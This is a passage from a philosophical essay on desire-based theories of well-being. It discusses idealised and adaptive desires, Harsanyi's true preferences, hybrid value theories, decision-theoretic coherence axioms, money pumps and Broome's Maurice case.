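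Because the principle doesn't assess what people care about, it can also give a kind person a reason to promote cruelty. Suppose a kind woman knows that five years in her office will turn her into someone like Hugo. If she will then have a reason to make a colleague suffer, the principle gives her a reason now to help bring that suffering about. Sobel admits that cases where a person's present and later values conflict are difficult and need more discussion. He can't set this case aside on the grounds that cruelty isn't worth caring about, since that would be a substantive standard.

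### Wanting to be badly off

Some people want to suffer. Heathwood discusses Kraut's case of a man who feels guilty about his past crimes and punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job, which makes him miserable. He may have no false beliefs about his crimes or the job, so full information needn't change his mind.

Heathwood explains the harm by pointing out that being bored involves wanting to be doing something else, so the job frustrates the man's desires all day. It also satisfies his desire to be badly off, and that satisfaction is good in itself for him. But the frustrations must outweigh it, because otherwise he wouldn't be badly off and the desire wouldn't be satisfied.

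This leads to a paradox if the desire is strong enough. Suppose that satisfying a desire adds its strength to a person's well-being, and frustrating it subtracts the same amount. Suppose also that the man's other frustrations come to −6, and that he has a desire of strength 10 for his total to be negative. If that desire is satisfied, his total is −6 + 10 = 4, which isn't negative, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his total is −6 − 10 = −16, so it is satisfied. Heathwood replies that the same puzzle arises for someone who wants most of her desires to be frustrated, whatever well-being consists in. That seems fair, so desire theorists don't have to solve the puzzle by themselves.

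Not every idealiser can use this explanation, because it depends on adding up many satisfactions and frustrations. A theory like Railton's relies instead on the informed self's overall preference for the actual person. If the informed self also thinks that he deserves to suffer, he may want the actual man to keep the job, and the theory then implies that the job is good for the man. Here the simple theory of actual desires accounts for the harm better than the idealised one.

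### The grass-counter and the radio man

Rawls's grass-counter is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, but the only thing he enjoys is counting blades of grass. Rawls thought we would first look for some other explanation, for example that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. If we found none, he would accept that the man's good lies in a life built around counting grass.

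Heathwood accepts this too, and suggests that people who call the activity pointless may mean that it lacks excellence. He argues that they can't just mean that it serves no further purpose, because that is no objection to something a person wants for its own sake. They also can't mean that it is morally neutral, since the same is true of playing the piano or collecting stamps. A lack of excellence would make the man's life worse on a scale other than well-being, and we would probably harm him if we made him stop.

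If the man loves counting grass, this seems right. His parents are a harder case, because they might be dismayed for his sake and not just disappointed in him. Heathwood would say that we want the people we love to achieve worthwhile things as well as to be well off. The parents could answer that a worthwhile life is part of what they mean by being well off. The disagreement is then partly about what "well-being" covers, which more facts about counting grass would not settle.

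Warren Quinn's radio man has a stranger desire, a disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not because he wants to hear anything. Quinn couldn't see how this gave the man even a weak reason to turn on radios, and took the case to count against desire-based theories of reasons. Heathwood extends the case to well-being. If benefits always give a person reasons, and the man has no reason to turn on radios, then turning them on doesn't benefit him.

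More information wouldn't obviously remove the radio man's desire, since he isn't wrong about what radios do. The better response is to deny that his desire is of the right kind. Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction is meant to handle compulsive cases, and he includes the radio man among them. The restriction treats the radio man differently from the grass-counter, who is delighted by what he does, without requiring a judgement about whether radios or lawns are more worth caring about.

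A theorist could instead require people to be able to say what they see in the things they want. Elizabeth Anscombe asked this of someone who claimed to want a saucer of mud. The grass-counter might say that counting is soothing, while the radio man would have nothing to say. But if he said that he likes radios to be on, it is hard to see how the theorist could judge whether that answer is adequate without some view about what is worth wanting. Hugo would pass either test, because his colleague's suffering attracts him and he can say that he would enjoy it.

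### Desires adapted to deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable to describe adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. Amartya Sen argued that people who are deprived for long enough learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed not to resent this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor.

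Adaptive desires trouble people because of how they came about and what is missing from them. Their objects need not be bad, and nobody doubts that it is permissible to satisfy them. These desires are awkward for a desire theory of well-being, and more so for a government that relies on one, because lowering people's hopes might be the cheapest way to satisfy their desires. Heathwood grants that someone with adaptive desires seems to be in an unfortunate situation, and that the desire theory may be unable to accommodate this.

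Heathwood's earlier discussion of advertising suggests a partial reply. He imagines a man who stays up late watching infomercials and comes to want a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner. If the man is still pleased with it when it arrives, Heathwood thinks it benefits him, even if we dislike how he came to want it. Similarly, a poor woman's small pleasures may be good for her. Hunger and exhaustion also frustrate desires that hardly anyone loses, so a desire theorist can explain much of the harm deprivation does. But this doesn't explain why she is worse off without the schooling she has stopped wanting.

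Full information corrects adaptive preferences better than cruel ones, because people often adapt without knowing how others live. The women in Nussbaum's example changed their minds once they had thought about their situation. But full information also includes the fact that some things are out of reach, and that fact may keep a person's hopes low. Sidgwick avoided this problem by asking what someone would want if he believed he could get it by his own efforts. A fully informed woman who knows that no school will ever admit her can't believe she could get an education that way. The theorist has to ask what she would want if the schools were open to her, which changes her circumstances rather than adding to her information.

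That supposition contains no normative terms, but the theorist has to limit it somehow. Most old people have stopped wanting to be young again, and few of us think that they are deprived despite their contentment. If the theorist supposes that schooling is available but doesn't suppose the same of youth, she has to explain the difference. The natural explanation is that someone *ought* to have let the woman go to school.

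## Does a theory stop being desire-based once it counts only reasonable desires?

A theorist who can't avoid words like "ought" can use them openly, and hold that what is good for a person is what that person would want if they were fully informed and all their desires were reasonable. That deals with Hugo, since it isn't reasonable to want a colleague to suffer. But according to premise 4 of the dilemma, her theory is no longer desire-based, because the standard of reasonableness settles what is good and the person's desires don't. Premise 4 seems true of some standards and false of others.

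### The redundancy argument

The usual case for premise 4 is that a standard makes the desires redundant:

1. A's ideal self wants X because X is worth wanting.
2. If so, X's being worth wanting is what makes X good for A.
3. If that is what makes X good for A, the ideal self's desire adds nothing.
4. So X isn't good for A because of anyone's desire, and the theory isn't desire-based.

T. M. Scanlon has argued along these lines. According to Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Scanlon thinks people desire things like friendship and knowledge because they understand that these things are good, and denies that desiring them is what makes them good for people. If he is right, an ideal person's desires look like Bykvist's "idle wheel".

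But a standard can permit several desires that nobody could satisfy together. Suppose Ines could become a cellist or run a hill farm, but not both. Both aims are equally worth wanting, and her ideal self wants the farm. The ideal self might explain this by saying that farming is a worthwhile way to live, so premise 1 can be true. But playing the cello is just as worthwhile, so this can't explain why the farm is the better life *for Ines*. Premise 2 therefore fails, at least as a complete explanation.

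A critic might reply that both lives would be good for Ines and that her desire only breaks the tie. The two views differ in a case where Ines, fully informed, wants neither life. If her desires only break ties, either life would still be good for her, but if a life is good for her only because she wants it, neither would be.

### Filters and generators

A standard can act as a filter, which excludes some desires and lets the rest ground value, or as a generator, which supplies the desires that an ideal person must have.

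Suppose Ines and Tom can each pursue one of four aims. The numbers show how strongly they would want each aim if they were fully informed.

| Aim | Ines | Tom | Does the filter allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the cello | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Running a hill farm | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| Studying moths | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Ruining a rival | 9 | 1 | No |

Without a standard, ruining her rival would be best for Ines. With the filter, the farm is best for her and moths are best for Tom. The filter leaves three aims, and only Ines's and Tom's desires can explain why different ones are best for them. If we replaced the filter with a generator that requires everyone to want to play the cello above all else, music would be best for both of them, whatever numbers we put in the table.

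A strict filter that allowed only the cello would still differ from the generator. If Ines had no wish to play, nothing on the list would be good for her under the strict filter, but the cello would still be good for her under the generator.

Wills are similar. English law doesn't let a person who witnesses a will inherit under it. That rule explains why the witness gets nothing, but to explain why a dead woman's house goes to her niece and not to her nephew, we have to mention what she wanted.

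### Harsanyi's true preferences

Harsanyi was a utilitarian who judged societies by the average utility of their members, so he needed an account of what is good for each member. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he bases that account on "preference autonomy", the principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for him. He also thinks it is absurd to claim that we have the same duty to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones.

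Harsanyi reconciles these two thoughts by distinguishing manifest preferences from true ones and counting only the true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those shown in what he does, and they may come from factual mistakes, careless logic or strong emotion. His true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice".

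Harsanyi's standard of rational choice is procedural, and it works as a filter. It would be a generator if choosing rationally meant choosing sensible things, because the right state of mind would then be whichever one makes people want sensible things. But earlier in the paper Harsanyi defines rational behaviour as the consistent pursuit of well-defined goals, in line with well-defined priorities. A man too angry to remember his own priorities fails this test, while a cold and methodical sadist can pass it. Harsanyi also says that we can make sense of someone's wanting what is "bad for him" only if his preferences at some deeper level conflict with what he is trying to get.

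Consistency alone may not identify a single state of mind as the most conducive to rational choice. A widow might have one set of priorities in the months after her husband's death and another two years later, each internally consistent. Harsanyi would have to say which of her two states of mind is more conducive. If he picks the later one because its priorities are wiser, he has brought in a substantive standard.

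When Harsanyi discusses drug addiction in the later paper, he keeps to the procedural reading. If an addict considers the facts carefully and decides that he would be better off keeping his habit, Harsanyi thinks we have to accept this as his informed preference. He treats a dying patient's decision about painkillers in the same way, and mentions that Freud refused strong ones because he wanted to be able to think. The addict's question is a little odd, however, because on Harsanyi's theory whether he would be *better off* depends on what he will prefer once he has finished thinking. To avoid circular reasoning, he has to compare the euphoria with the damage to his health and family and decide which life he prefers, without first asking which is better for him.

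Harsanyi adds that a preference must be genuine. He excludes a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands all day, and tastes that people talk themselves into for the sake of fashion. Applying this test needn't involve judging what is worth wanting, since someone who has convinced himself that he loves opera fails it even if opera is worth loving.

### Sadism and envy

A methodical sadist can pass Harsanyi's test for true preferences, so Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy, when he defines social utility. This filter is substantive, but he applies it when he adds up people's utilities, after he has explained what true preferences are. He wouldn't need it if cruelty could never survive ideal reflection.

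His account of a person's own good can therefore remain desire-based. Hugo's success may still be good for Hugo, though it doesn't count when we decide what society should do. Heathwood reached a similar conclusion about the terrorist by a different argument.

The exclusion does need a moral judgement that people's preferences don't supply. Harsanyi derives his averaging formula from a few axioms. One of them implies that if somebody prefers A to B, and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. Suppose an envious man wants a painting in his neighbour's attic to rot, while the neighbour has forgotten it and nobody else minds. If we apply the axiom to everyone's preferences as they stand, it is morally better for the painting to rot. To avoid this result, Harsanyi has to apply the axiom only to the preferences that remain after the exclusion. He calls the axiom "hardly objectionable",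 but that seems true only if we have already excluded envy.

### Worth that comes from desire

Harsanyi's answer to Scanlon suggests another reply to the redundancy argument. He concedes that, except when we act on impulse, we desire things on the assumption that they will be good for us. But he says we know that it is good to have friends because we have learned, from our own experience or other people's, that friends satisfy our desires for company, emotional support and fun. Friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who didn't want one another's company and couldn't enjoy it, even if they understood how useful it was to have allies.

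On this view, Ines's ideal self may want friends because they are worth having, and they may be worth having because of her more basic desires. If so, premise 3 fails. The redundancy argument works only if things are worth wanting independently of what people desire, which Harsanyi denies.

The solitary creatures don't prove Harsanyi right, because they lack more than the desire for company. They can't enjoy it either, so a hedonist would agree that friendship has no intrinsic value for them. Someone who thinks that a creature's good depends on its nature could agree too. A better test would be a woman who would enjoy having friends but, even fully informed, doesn't want any. If desires alone make things good, friendship isn't good for her. Harsanyi also appeals to people's needs, which might give a different answer, since people can need things they don't want.

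Harsanyi's answer also doesn't exclude Hugo's desire. If things are worth wanting because they satisfy our basic desires, and hurting rivals satisfies one of Hugo's, then hurting them is worth wanting for him. Harsanyi could object only if the desire conflicted with something that mattered more to Hugo.

### Griffin's informed desires

James Griffin thought that people would want very different things if they fully appreciated the nature of everything they could desire. The word "appreciate" is as ambiguous here as it was with pain. A woman can appreciate exactly what caviar tastes like and find it revolting, but someone who "appreciates caviar" likes it and can tell what is good about it.

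If Griffin meant only accurate understanding, his theory resembles the full-information theories of the previous sections, and Sobel lists him with their supporters. Shemmer instead reads Griffin as thinking that desires are subordinate to what is good, because it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable. An informed desire then responds to a value that is already there, so desire is again tracking value.

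Shemmer objects that Griffin needs an independent account of what is good, and that the history of philosophy is full of failed attempts to find one. He thinks this is why philosophers since Hobbes have tried to base the good on desire. This history is a reason for pessimism more than an argument, and someone who believes that friendship and knowledge are good regardless of desire will say that the attempts haven't all failed. Still, someone who turned to desires because she had given up on finding independent goods can't accept Griffin's view on this reading.

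Reasonableness could instead depend on the person's own aims. Shemmer proposes that Railton's ideal adviser should want you to have a desire only if she could justify it to you, or at least to someone you have reason to trust. She can easily justify your losing the desire to drink petrol, since you want to stay alive. But suppose you have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and after tasting vanilla she prefers it. Shemmer thinks her experience *caused* her preference without justifying it, so she can't reasonably want you to want vanilla unless it has some feature you already care about.

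Shemmer concludes that an adviser who meets this requirement can't recommend enough. In one of his examples, a man goes to see a Bond film and has a terrible time. It is a good action film, but it makes him wish for something less violent and more subtle. Most of us would say he would have been better off at a drama. But he wanted a good action film and he saw one, so the adviser had no grounds for changing his mind. Shemmer also imagines a man who hates gay people. His informed self spends two weeks on an island with a gay man, comes to respect gay people and wants to move to San Francisco. The informed self thinks that prejudice is holding the actual man back, but can't justify this to him in terms of anything the actual man wants.

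Shemmer gives up on the film example too quickly. The man presumably also wanted to enjoy his evening, and the adviser knows that he won't. Shemmer says it would be circular to appeal to pleasure, because a desire-based theory should explain what pleasure is. But we can explain pleasure in terms of desire without mentioning well-being. On one view that Heathwood describes, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it. The adviser can then appeal to the man's wish for a pleasant evening without circularity. The prejudiced man is a harder case, since he may not want any happiness that requires him to stop despising people.

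### Both wanted and worth wanting

According to some hybrid theories, a thing is good for a person only if she wants it *and* it is worth wanting. As a simple model, we could multiply the strength of a desire by the worth of its object:

> value for A = strength of A's desire × worth of the object

Suppose the cello has a worth of 4, the farm 2, moths 3 and ruining a rival 0. Multiplying the strength of Ines's desire for each by its worth gives the cello a value of 5 × 4 = 20 for her, the farm 8 × 2 = 16, moths 3 × 3 = 9 and her rival's ruin 9 × 0 = 0. The cello is best for her, although she wants the farm more. Moths are best for Tom, with a value of 7 × 3 = 21.

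Desire isn't redundant in this theory, since the cello would be worth 0 to Ines if she had no desire to play. Yet the theory doesn't seem to be desire-based, because her desires count only where their objects merit them. Sobel put the similar view about loving beautiful things on Socrates' side. So a theorist can refute the redundancy argument without showing that her theory is desire-based.

Sobel's example of flannel pyjamas illustrates the difference. If flannel has no special merit, the hybrid theorist has to say that preferring it to cotton makes no difference to what is good for someone, which is hard to believe. She could avoid this by giving every harmless object a worth of 1 and every vile one 0. But that would replace her graded scale of worth with a filter, and how good the remaining objects are for someone would depend entirely on that person's desires.

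### Does "rational" bring in an independent standard?

Even a theorist who uses only a procedural filter has to defend her choice of procedure. Arthur Ripstein argues that there are many possible idealisations, and that we can't choose between them without looking at their results. To judge the results, we need "an independent standard of practical reason". Sobel, who quotes this argument, thinks the double-blind ice cream test answers it. He also denies, without argument, that looking at the results must involve an independent standard. It might not if, for example, Ines considers what she would want on Tuesdays and rejects that idealisation because she sees nothing there that she cares about. She would be judging the results by her own concerns.

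Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, takes the charge further. He argues against theorists who believe that people have reasons for action but deny that any normative facts are independent of people's responses. These theorists say that our reasons depend on how we would respond in ideal conditions. Lillehammer asks what makes those conditions "rationally privileged" over, for example, being drunk.

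She can't say that ideal conditions lead people towards ends that are rational anyway, because that would concede that there are independent normative facts. She also can't say that the conditions are rational in themselves, since that would be an independent normative fact too, about conditions rather than ends. If she says that we would approve of these conditions under some further set of conditions, Lillehammer will ask what is special about the further set, and so on without end. If the further conditions are the same as the original ones, her argument is circular, because someone who doubts the authority of full information won't be reassured that fully informed people approve of it.

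Lillehammer also strengthens the earlier doubt about Jurjako's comparison between colours and reasons. We can choose a test for colour because it suits our purposes, without asking whether those purposes are rational. But a theory of reasons is an account of which purposes are rational, so it can't take any purpose for granted.

Lillehammer's opponent might reply that everyone has the same problem. If preventing torture is a rational end whatever people want, we can ask what makes it so, and if the answer is that it prevents gratuitous cruelty, we can ask why that matters. Lillehammer says that his own side can stop explaining at that point because it already accepts independent normative facts. That seems fair, and I see no good way for his opponent to do the same.

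Lillehammer's argument succeeds against someone who wants no independent norms at all, but a desire-based theorist can accept that there are facts about how to deliberate rationally and deny that there are any about which ends are worth having. Lillehammer recognises this position and describes it as a realist analogue of the one he is attacking. It makes her theory less metaphysically modest, but it passes the independence test, because the test rules out only assumptions about what is good and a norm of careful reasoning doesn't contain any.

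A chair can close a meeting by declaring it closed only because the society's rules give the chair that power. But the rules don't determine when it ought to end, and it is still the declaration that closes the meeting. Similarly, a norm of rationality might give authority to Ines's informed desires without itself requiring her to become a farmer.

A theory stays desire-based only if its norm of rationality includes no standard for what to want. If being rational includes not wanting other people to suffer, the norm is substantive. Even a purely procedural norm could generate the desires that the theory counts if, as Michael Smith expects, all fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

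Desire-based theories of reasons also face a difficulty of their own. If Ines has a reason to deliberate carefully no matter what she wants, at least one of her reasons doesn't come from her desires. A theorist could reply that norms of rationality determine which desires give people reasons, without being reasons themselves. Theories of well-being avoid the difficulty, because an obligation to reason carefully isn't part of anyone's good.

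Lillehammer is drawn to a hybrid theory of reasons, on which some reasons come from ideal deliberation and others from the ends themselves. If a fully informed person freely decides to break a minor promise, he thinks it plausible that her decision prevails. But if she decides to start a universal holocaust, the nature of what she has chosen prevails. On this theory, desire and worth can each provide reasons separately, whereas in the multiplication model neither provides a reason without the other. A theorist who accepts only procedural norms has to say that the decision to start a holocaust could also give the person a reason, if she had no conflicting desires.

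### Which of these views are desire-based?

The three tests from the start separate the views fairly well.

| View | Grounding | Variation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's true preferences, if "rational" means consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Railton's adviser, limited as Shemmer proposes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A filter that excludes only cruelty | Yes, for the desires that remain | Yes | No |
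| A hybrid theory with graded worth | No | Yes | No |
| Griffin's informed desires, as Shemmer reads them | No | Yes, if several aims are reasonable | No |
| A generator that requires one aim | No | No | No |

The views that pass all three tests exclude Hugo's desire only if it frustrates his other aims. The cruelty filter is harder to classify. It excludes his desire, but people's desires still settle nearly everything else, so it is an exaggeration to say that the standard, "and not anyone's desires", settles what is good. However, the filter presupposes that cruelty isn't worth wanting, and Hugo's desires can't explain why.

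It may also be hard to stop such a filter from generating reasons of its own. The obvious explanation for why the colleague's suffering isn't worth wanting is that it is bad. If it is bad whatever Hugo wants, he seems to have a reason to prevent it whatever he wants, and the theorist has accepted a reason that doesn't depend on desire. This is less of a problem if her theory is only about well-being, because preventing the suffering could be worth doing without being good for Hugo.

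Premise 4 also concerns a standard that removes *all* bad desires, including pointless ones. If a theorist excludes cruel desires but allows all harmless ones, counting grass is still good for Rawls's grass-counter. To exclude his desire too, she has to require that an aim have some merit apart from being wanted. Her theory is then the hybrid theory, which also excludes the desire of the man who likes flannel pyjamas.

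## Can rules of consistent preference remove bad desires?

A rule that someone's preferences must be consistent doesn't require her aims to have any merit, so it would leave the man his flannel pyjamas. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe such a rule as part of the usual case for idealising. Someone might prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream, but "better for her" can't form a cycle. If preferences are to settle what is better for people, the theorist has to count the ones they would have if they were rational, and rationality must at least exclude cycles. Greaves and Lederman in effect accept the independence test too, since they don't let "rational" include any condition that rests on prior claims about what is objectively better.

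Formal coherence, which requires preferences to follow structural rules, therefore looks like a standard that a desire-based theorist can safely use. It would help her a great deal if cruel or pointless desires broke those rules.

### What the axioms require

Decision theory supplies the best-known rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, it gives a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which values are appropriate. Its central axioms for a person's preferences are these:

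1. *Completeness.* For any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
3. *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives her A with some chance, and C otherwise, to one that gives her B with the same chance, and C otherwise.

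For example, someone who prefers a holiday in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam should prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Cardiff is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't affect her choice.

A technical fourth axiom, continuity, requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as attractive to her as B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if her preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by the probability of that prize.

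Lotteries also show how far apart her options are. Suppose she likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If we give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but Bangkok is three quarters of the way up on either scale.

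Completeness is a doubtful requirement. It is unclear why a rational person must be able to say whether she would rather two more people learned to read or two more people lived to sixty. If a preference is merely a disposition to choose, she satisfies the axiom automatically, since she will pick something if she has to. But most philosophers think of preferences as attitudes that explain choices, and she may not have an attitude to every comparison. Richard Jeffrey suggested a weaker requirement, that she could fill in the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and has never compared either with cocoa meets this requirement, since she could consistently put cocoa above both, between them or below both. A theorist who insisted on completeness would have to credit her with a preference she doesn't have, and adding desires is harder to justify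 than removing them.

### Reversing every preference

Even if we accept all the axioms, they don't exclude any end. Take someone whose preferences satisfy them, and let u be a utility function that represents her preferences. Now imagine her opposite, who prefers B to A whenever she prefers A to B. The opposite satisfies the axioms too:

- *Completeness.* She ranks every pair of options, so her opposite ranks every pair the other way round.
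- *Transitivity.* If we turn a ranking upside down, we get another ranking and not a cycle.
- *Independence.* If adding the same chance of C to both sides never changes which side she prefers, it never changes which side her opposite prefers.
- *Continuity.* B is still between A and C, and the lottery that matched B for her matches it for her opposite.

The function −u represents the opposite's preferences, because the lottery with the highest expected value of u has the lowest expected value of −u. Multiplying by −1 reverses which of two options is higher, whereas a change of scale, such as from 0 and 1 to 1 and 5, keeps their order the same.

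Suppose Hugo gives a utility of 0 to his colleague's thriving, 3/4 to her losing a promotion and 1 to her being miserable. His opposite gives these outcomes 0, −3/4 and −1. Both are indifferent between the lost promotion and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of misery and a 1/4 chance of thriving. If one of Hugo's choices broke an axiom, his opposite's corresponding choice would break it too. A rule could condemn only Hugo only if it treated misery and happiness differently, and none of the axioms refers to either.

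A man could wish the colleague well, be like Hugo in every other way, and be just as coherent. Whatever numbers we give to outcomes, someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected number satisfies all the axioms. So we can describe such a man by changing only the numbers that concern the colleague. Reversing all of Hugo's preferences would give us a less clear example of a kind man, because his opposite would also prefer his own pain to his own pleasure.

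The axioms don't remove Harriet's malice either, even though she wishes she didn't have it. Suppose she gives an outcome 1 point if her co-worker suffers and 2 points if Harriet herself is free of malice. Her favourite outcome, with 3 points, is then the one in which her co-worker suffers and Harriet no longer wants her to. If her co-worker is fine and Harriet is free of malice, the outcome gets 2 points. If Harriet keeps her malice, it gets 1 point when her co-worker suffers and 0 when she doesn't. These preferences are strange, but they are complete and transitive, and Harriet can apply them to lotteries by taking expected values. A second-order desire conflicts with the desire it is about in the sense that Harriet can't be wholly content with herself, but having both needn't violate the axioms of decision theory.

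### A cycle and its repairs

Some people's preferences break the rules, and we might hope that making them consistent would also remove some of their bad desires. Suppose a woman planning a holiday prefers New York to San Francisco with strength 3, San Francisco to Los Angeles with strength 2, and Los Angeles to New York with strength 1. She would pay up to $100 per point of strength.

She has a ticket to Los Angeles. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket to San Francisco if she pays $50, and she agrees, since she would have paid up to $200. She then pays $50 to swap San Francisco for New York, for which she would have paid up to $300, and another $50 to swap New York for Los Angeles, for which she would have paid up to $100. She now has her original ticket and $150 less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. She preferred each swap to refusing it, yet she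 is worse off by her own standards.

This argument should appeal to desire-based theorists because it relies on the woman's wish to keep her money, not on any independent value in being consistent. But it proves less than they might like. She might see where the swaps are leading and turn down the first one, and if she never meets such a dealer, the cycle may cost her nothing. The argument gives her a good reason not to act on all three preferences in certain markets, but it is less clear that it shows anything wrong with having them.

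If she does want to get rid of the cycle, she can reverse any one of the preferences. The cost in the table is the strength of the preference she gives up.

| Preference she reverses | Her new order | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | 3 |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco | 2 |
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | 1 |

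She could also reverse two preferences, which would give her one of the other three orders, with a total change of 3, 4 or 5. Transitivity permits all six orders, so it requires her to change some of her preferences but doesn't determine which.

The axioms don't require the smallest repair, which has a size of 1 and leaves her with New York first. It is the obvious choice, but choosing it needs its own defence. Perhaps the woman's father lives in Los Angeles. She isn't looking forward to seeing him, so her preference for Los Angeles over New York is weak, but it might be the one she would be most ashamed to lose. A theorist could instead choose the repair that fits best with the rest of her values, but that requires a richer kind of coherence than the axioms describe.

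To apply the rule, we must also compare the strengths of the woman's preferences, and the lottery method can't measure them here. If New York were 3 points above San Francisco, and San Francisco 2 points above Los Angeles, New York would have to be 5 points above Los Angeles, but she prefers Los Angeles to New York. No utility function can represent her preferences until she has repaired them, so the theorist can't use one to choose the repair. The theorist has to measure strength in some other way, such as by how much the woman would pay to satisfy each preference or how strongly she feels about it. Which preference is weakest might depend on the measure, and then the repair would too.

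Even when everyone agrees how strong each preference is, the smallest change that makes someone's preferences consistent may keep a cruel desire and discard a decent one. Imagine a less settled Hugo who prefers ruining his colleague to having a quiet life (strength 3), a quiet life to a good reputation (strength 2), and a good reputation to ruining his colleague (strength 1). The smallest change is to reverse the weakest of these, his preference for a good reputation over ruining his colleague. He will then rank ruining his colleague first, a quiet life second and a good reputation last.

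### Broome's Maurice

The axioms may be weaker still. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate Humean also thinks that some combinations of preferences are irrational. One example is preferring act B to act A when you prefer A's consequences to B's and have no intrinsic preference between the acts. Another is preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A desire-based theorist who relies on formal coherence is a moderate Humean, and Broome argues that moderate Humeanism is unstable.

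His argument is about a man called Maurice. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the case, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. This looks like a cycle. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly when he could be climbing a mountain, though it isn't cowardly when he could be sightseeing. He thinks he has four alternatives and not three, and he ranks them like this:

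> home when he could go to Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home when he could go mountaineering

This list contains no cycle, and the redescription seems reasonable. Amartya Sen gave a similar example. A dinner guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but when choosing between the two apples he takes the small one because he doesn't want to be greedy. Nobody would call him irrational, because taking the big apple and leaving his host the small one is a different act from taking it and leaving her the orange.

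But anyone can use this trick. The woman with the tickets could treat Los Angeles when the alternative is New York as a different option from Los Angeles when the alternative is San Francisco. Her cycle would disappear even if she had no reason for the distinction. If we always allow this, nobody can break the rule of transitivity, so the rule requires nothing. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem. The money pump argument doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that she ends up with what she had at the start. She could insist that Los Angeles is a different holiday once she has turned down New York, and that she was paying for the difference.

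Broome considers two ways to stop this. A *rule of individuation* treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A *rule of indifference* lets Maurice divide up the outcomes as finely as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one. Suppose that the fear of looking like a coward doesn't justify a preference. Under the rule of individuation, staying at home is then a single outcome, and his preferences form a cycle again. Under the rule of indifference, there are two ways of staying at home, but he must like them equally. He prefers one of them to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the other, so he is still inconsistent. If the fear of looking like a coward does justify a preference, his preferences are consistent under both rules.

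Either rule requires someone to decide which differences justify a preference. A Humean can't say that a difference is too trivial to care about, because she would be calling a single preference irrational. Broome concludes that she can't stay moderate. If she accepts one of the rules, she is no longer a Humean. If she rejects both, rationality doesn't constrain what he calls practical preferences, which are preferences between alternatives that someone could actually choose between.

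This is a serious challenge to any theory that relies on coherence alone. A rule about which differences are worth caring about is a substantive standard. If transitivity cannot constrain preferences without such a rule, the procedural standard depends on a substantive one, and the theory fails the independence test.

### What can a Humean answer?

James Dreier suggested asking Maurice whether he really cares that staying at home means turning down a mountaineering trip. If he does, his preferences are rational. They aren't if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or doesn't care about the difference when someone points it out. To check, we could ask whether he ranks staying at home when he could have gone to Rome above going mountaineering, since he can have a view about that choice even though he can never face it.

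Mamou objects that this test picks out the wrong people. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same apparent cycle as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more than skiing. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may fail Dreier's test, because she likes skiing better than being at home whatever else was on offer. Alanis has the same concern about Rome and happens to pass the test, but what she tells us about home and mountaineering has nothing to do with why her preferences make sense.

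These cases show that Dreier shouldn't apply the same question to everyone, but they don't undermine his main idea. Mauricette distinguishes going to Rome when she could have stayed at home from going there when she could have gone skiing, and we can ask her about that difference. Mamou thinks it would be too demanding to require people to check every such comparison before they count as rational. That seems right for ordinary people, but an idealised person has plenty of time to make these checks.

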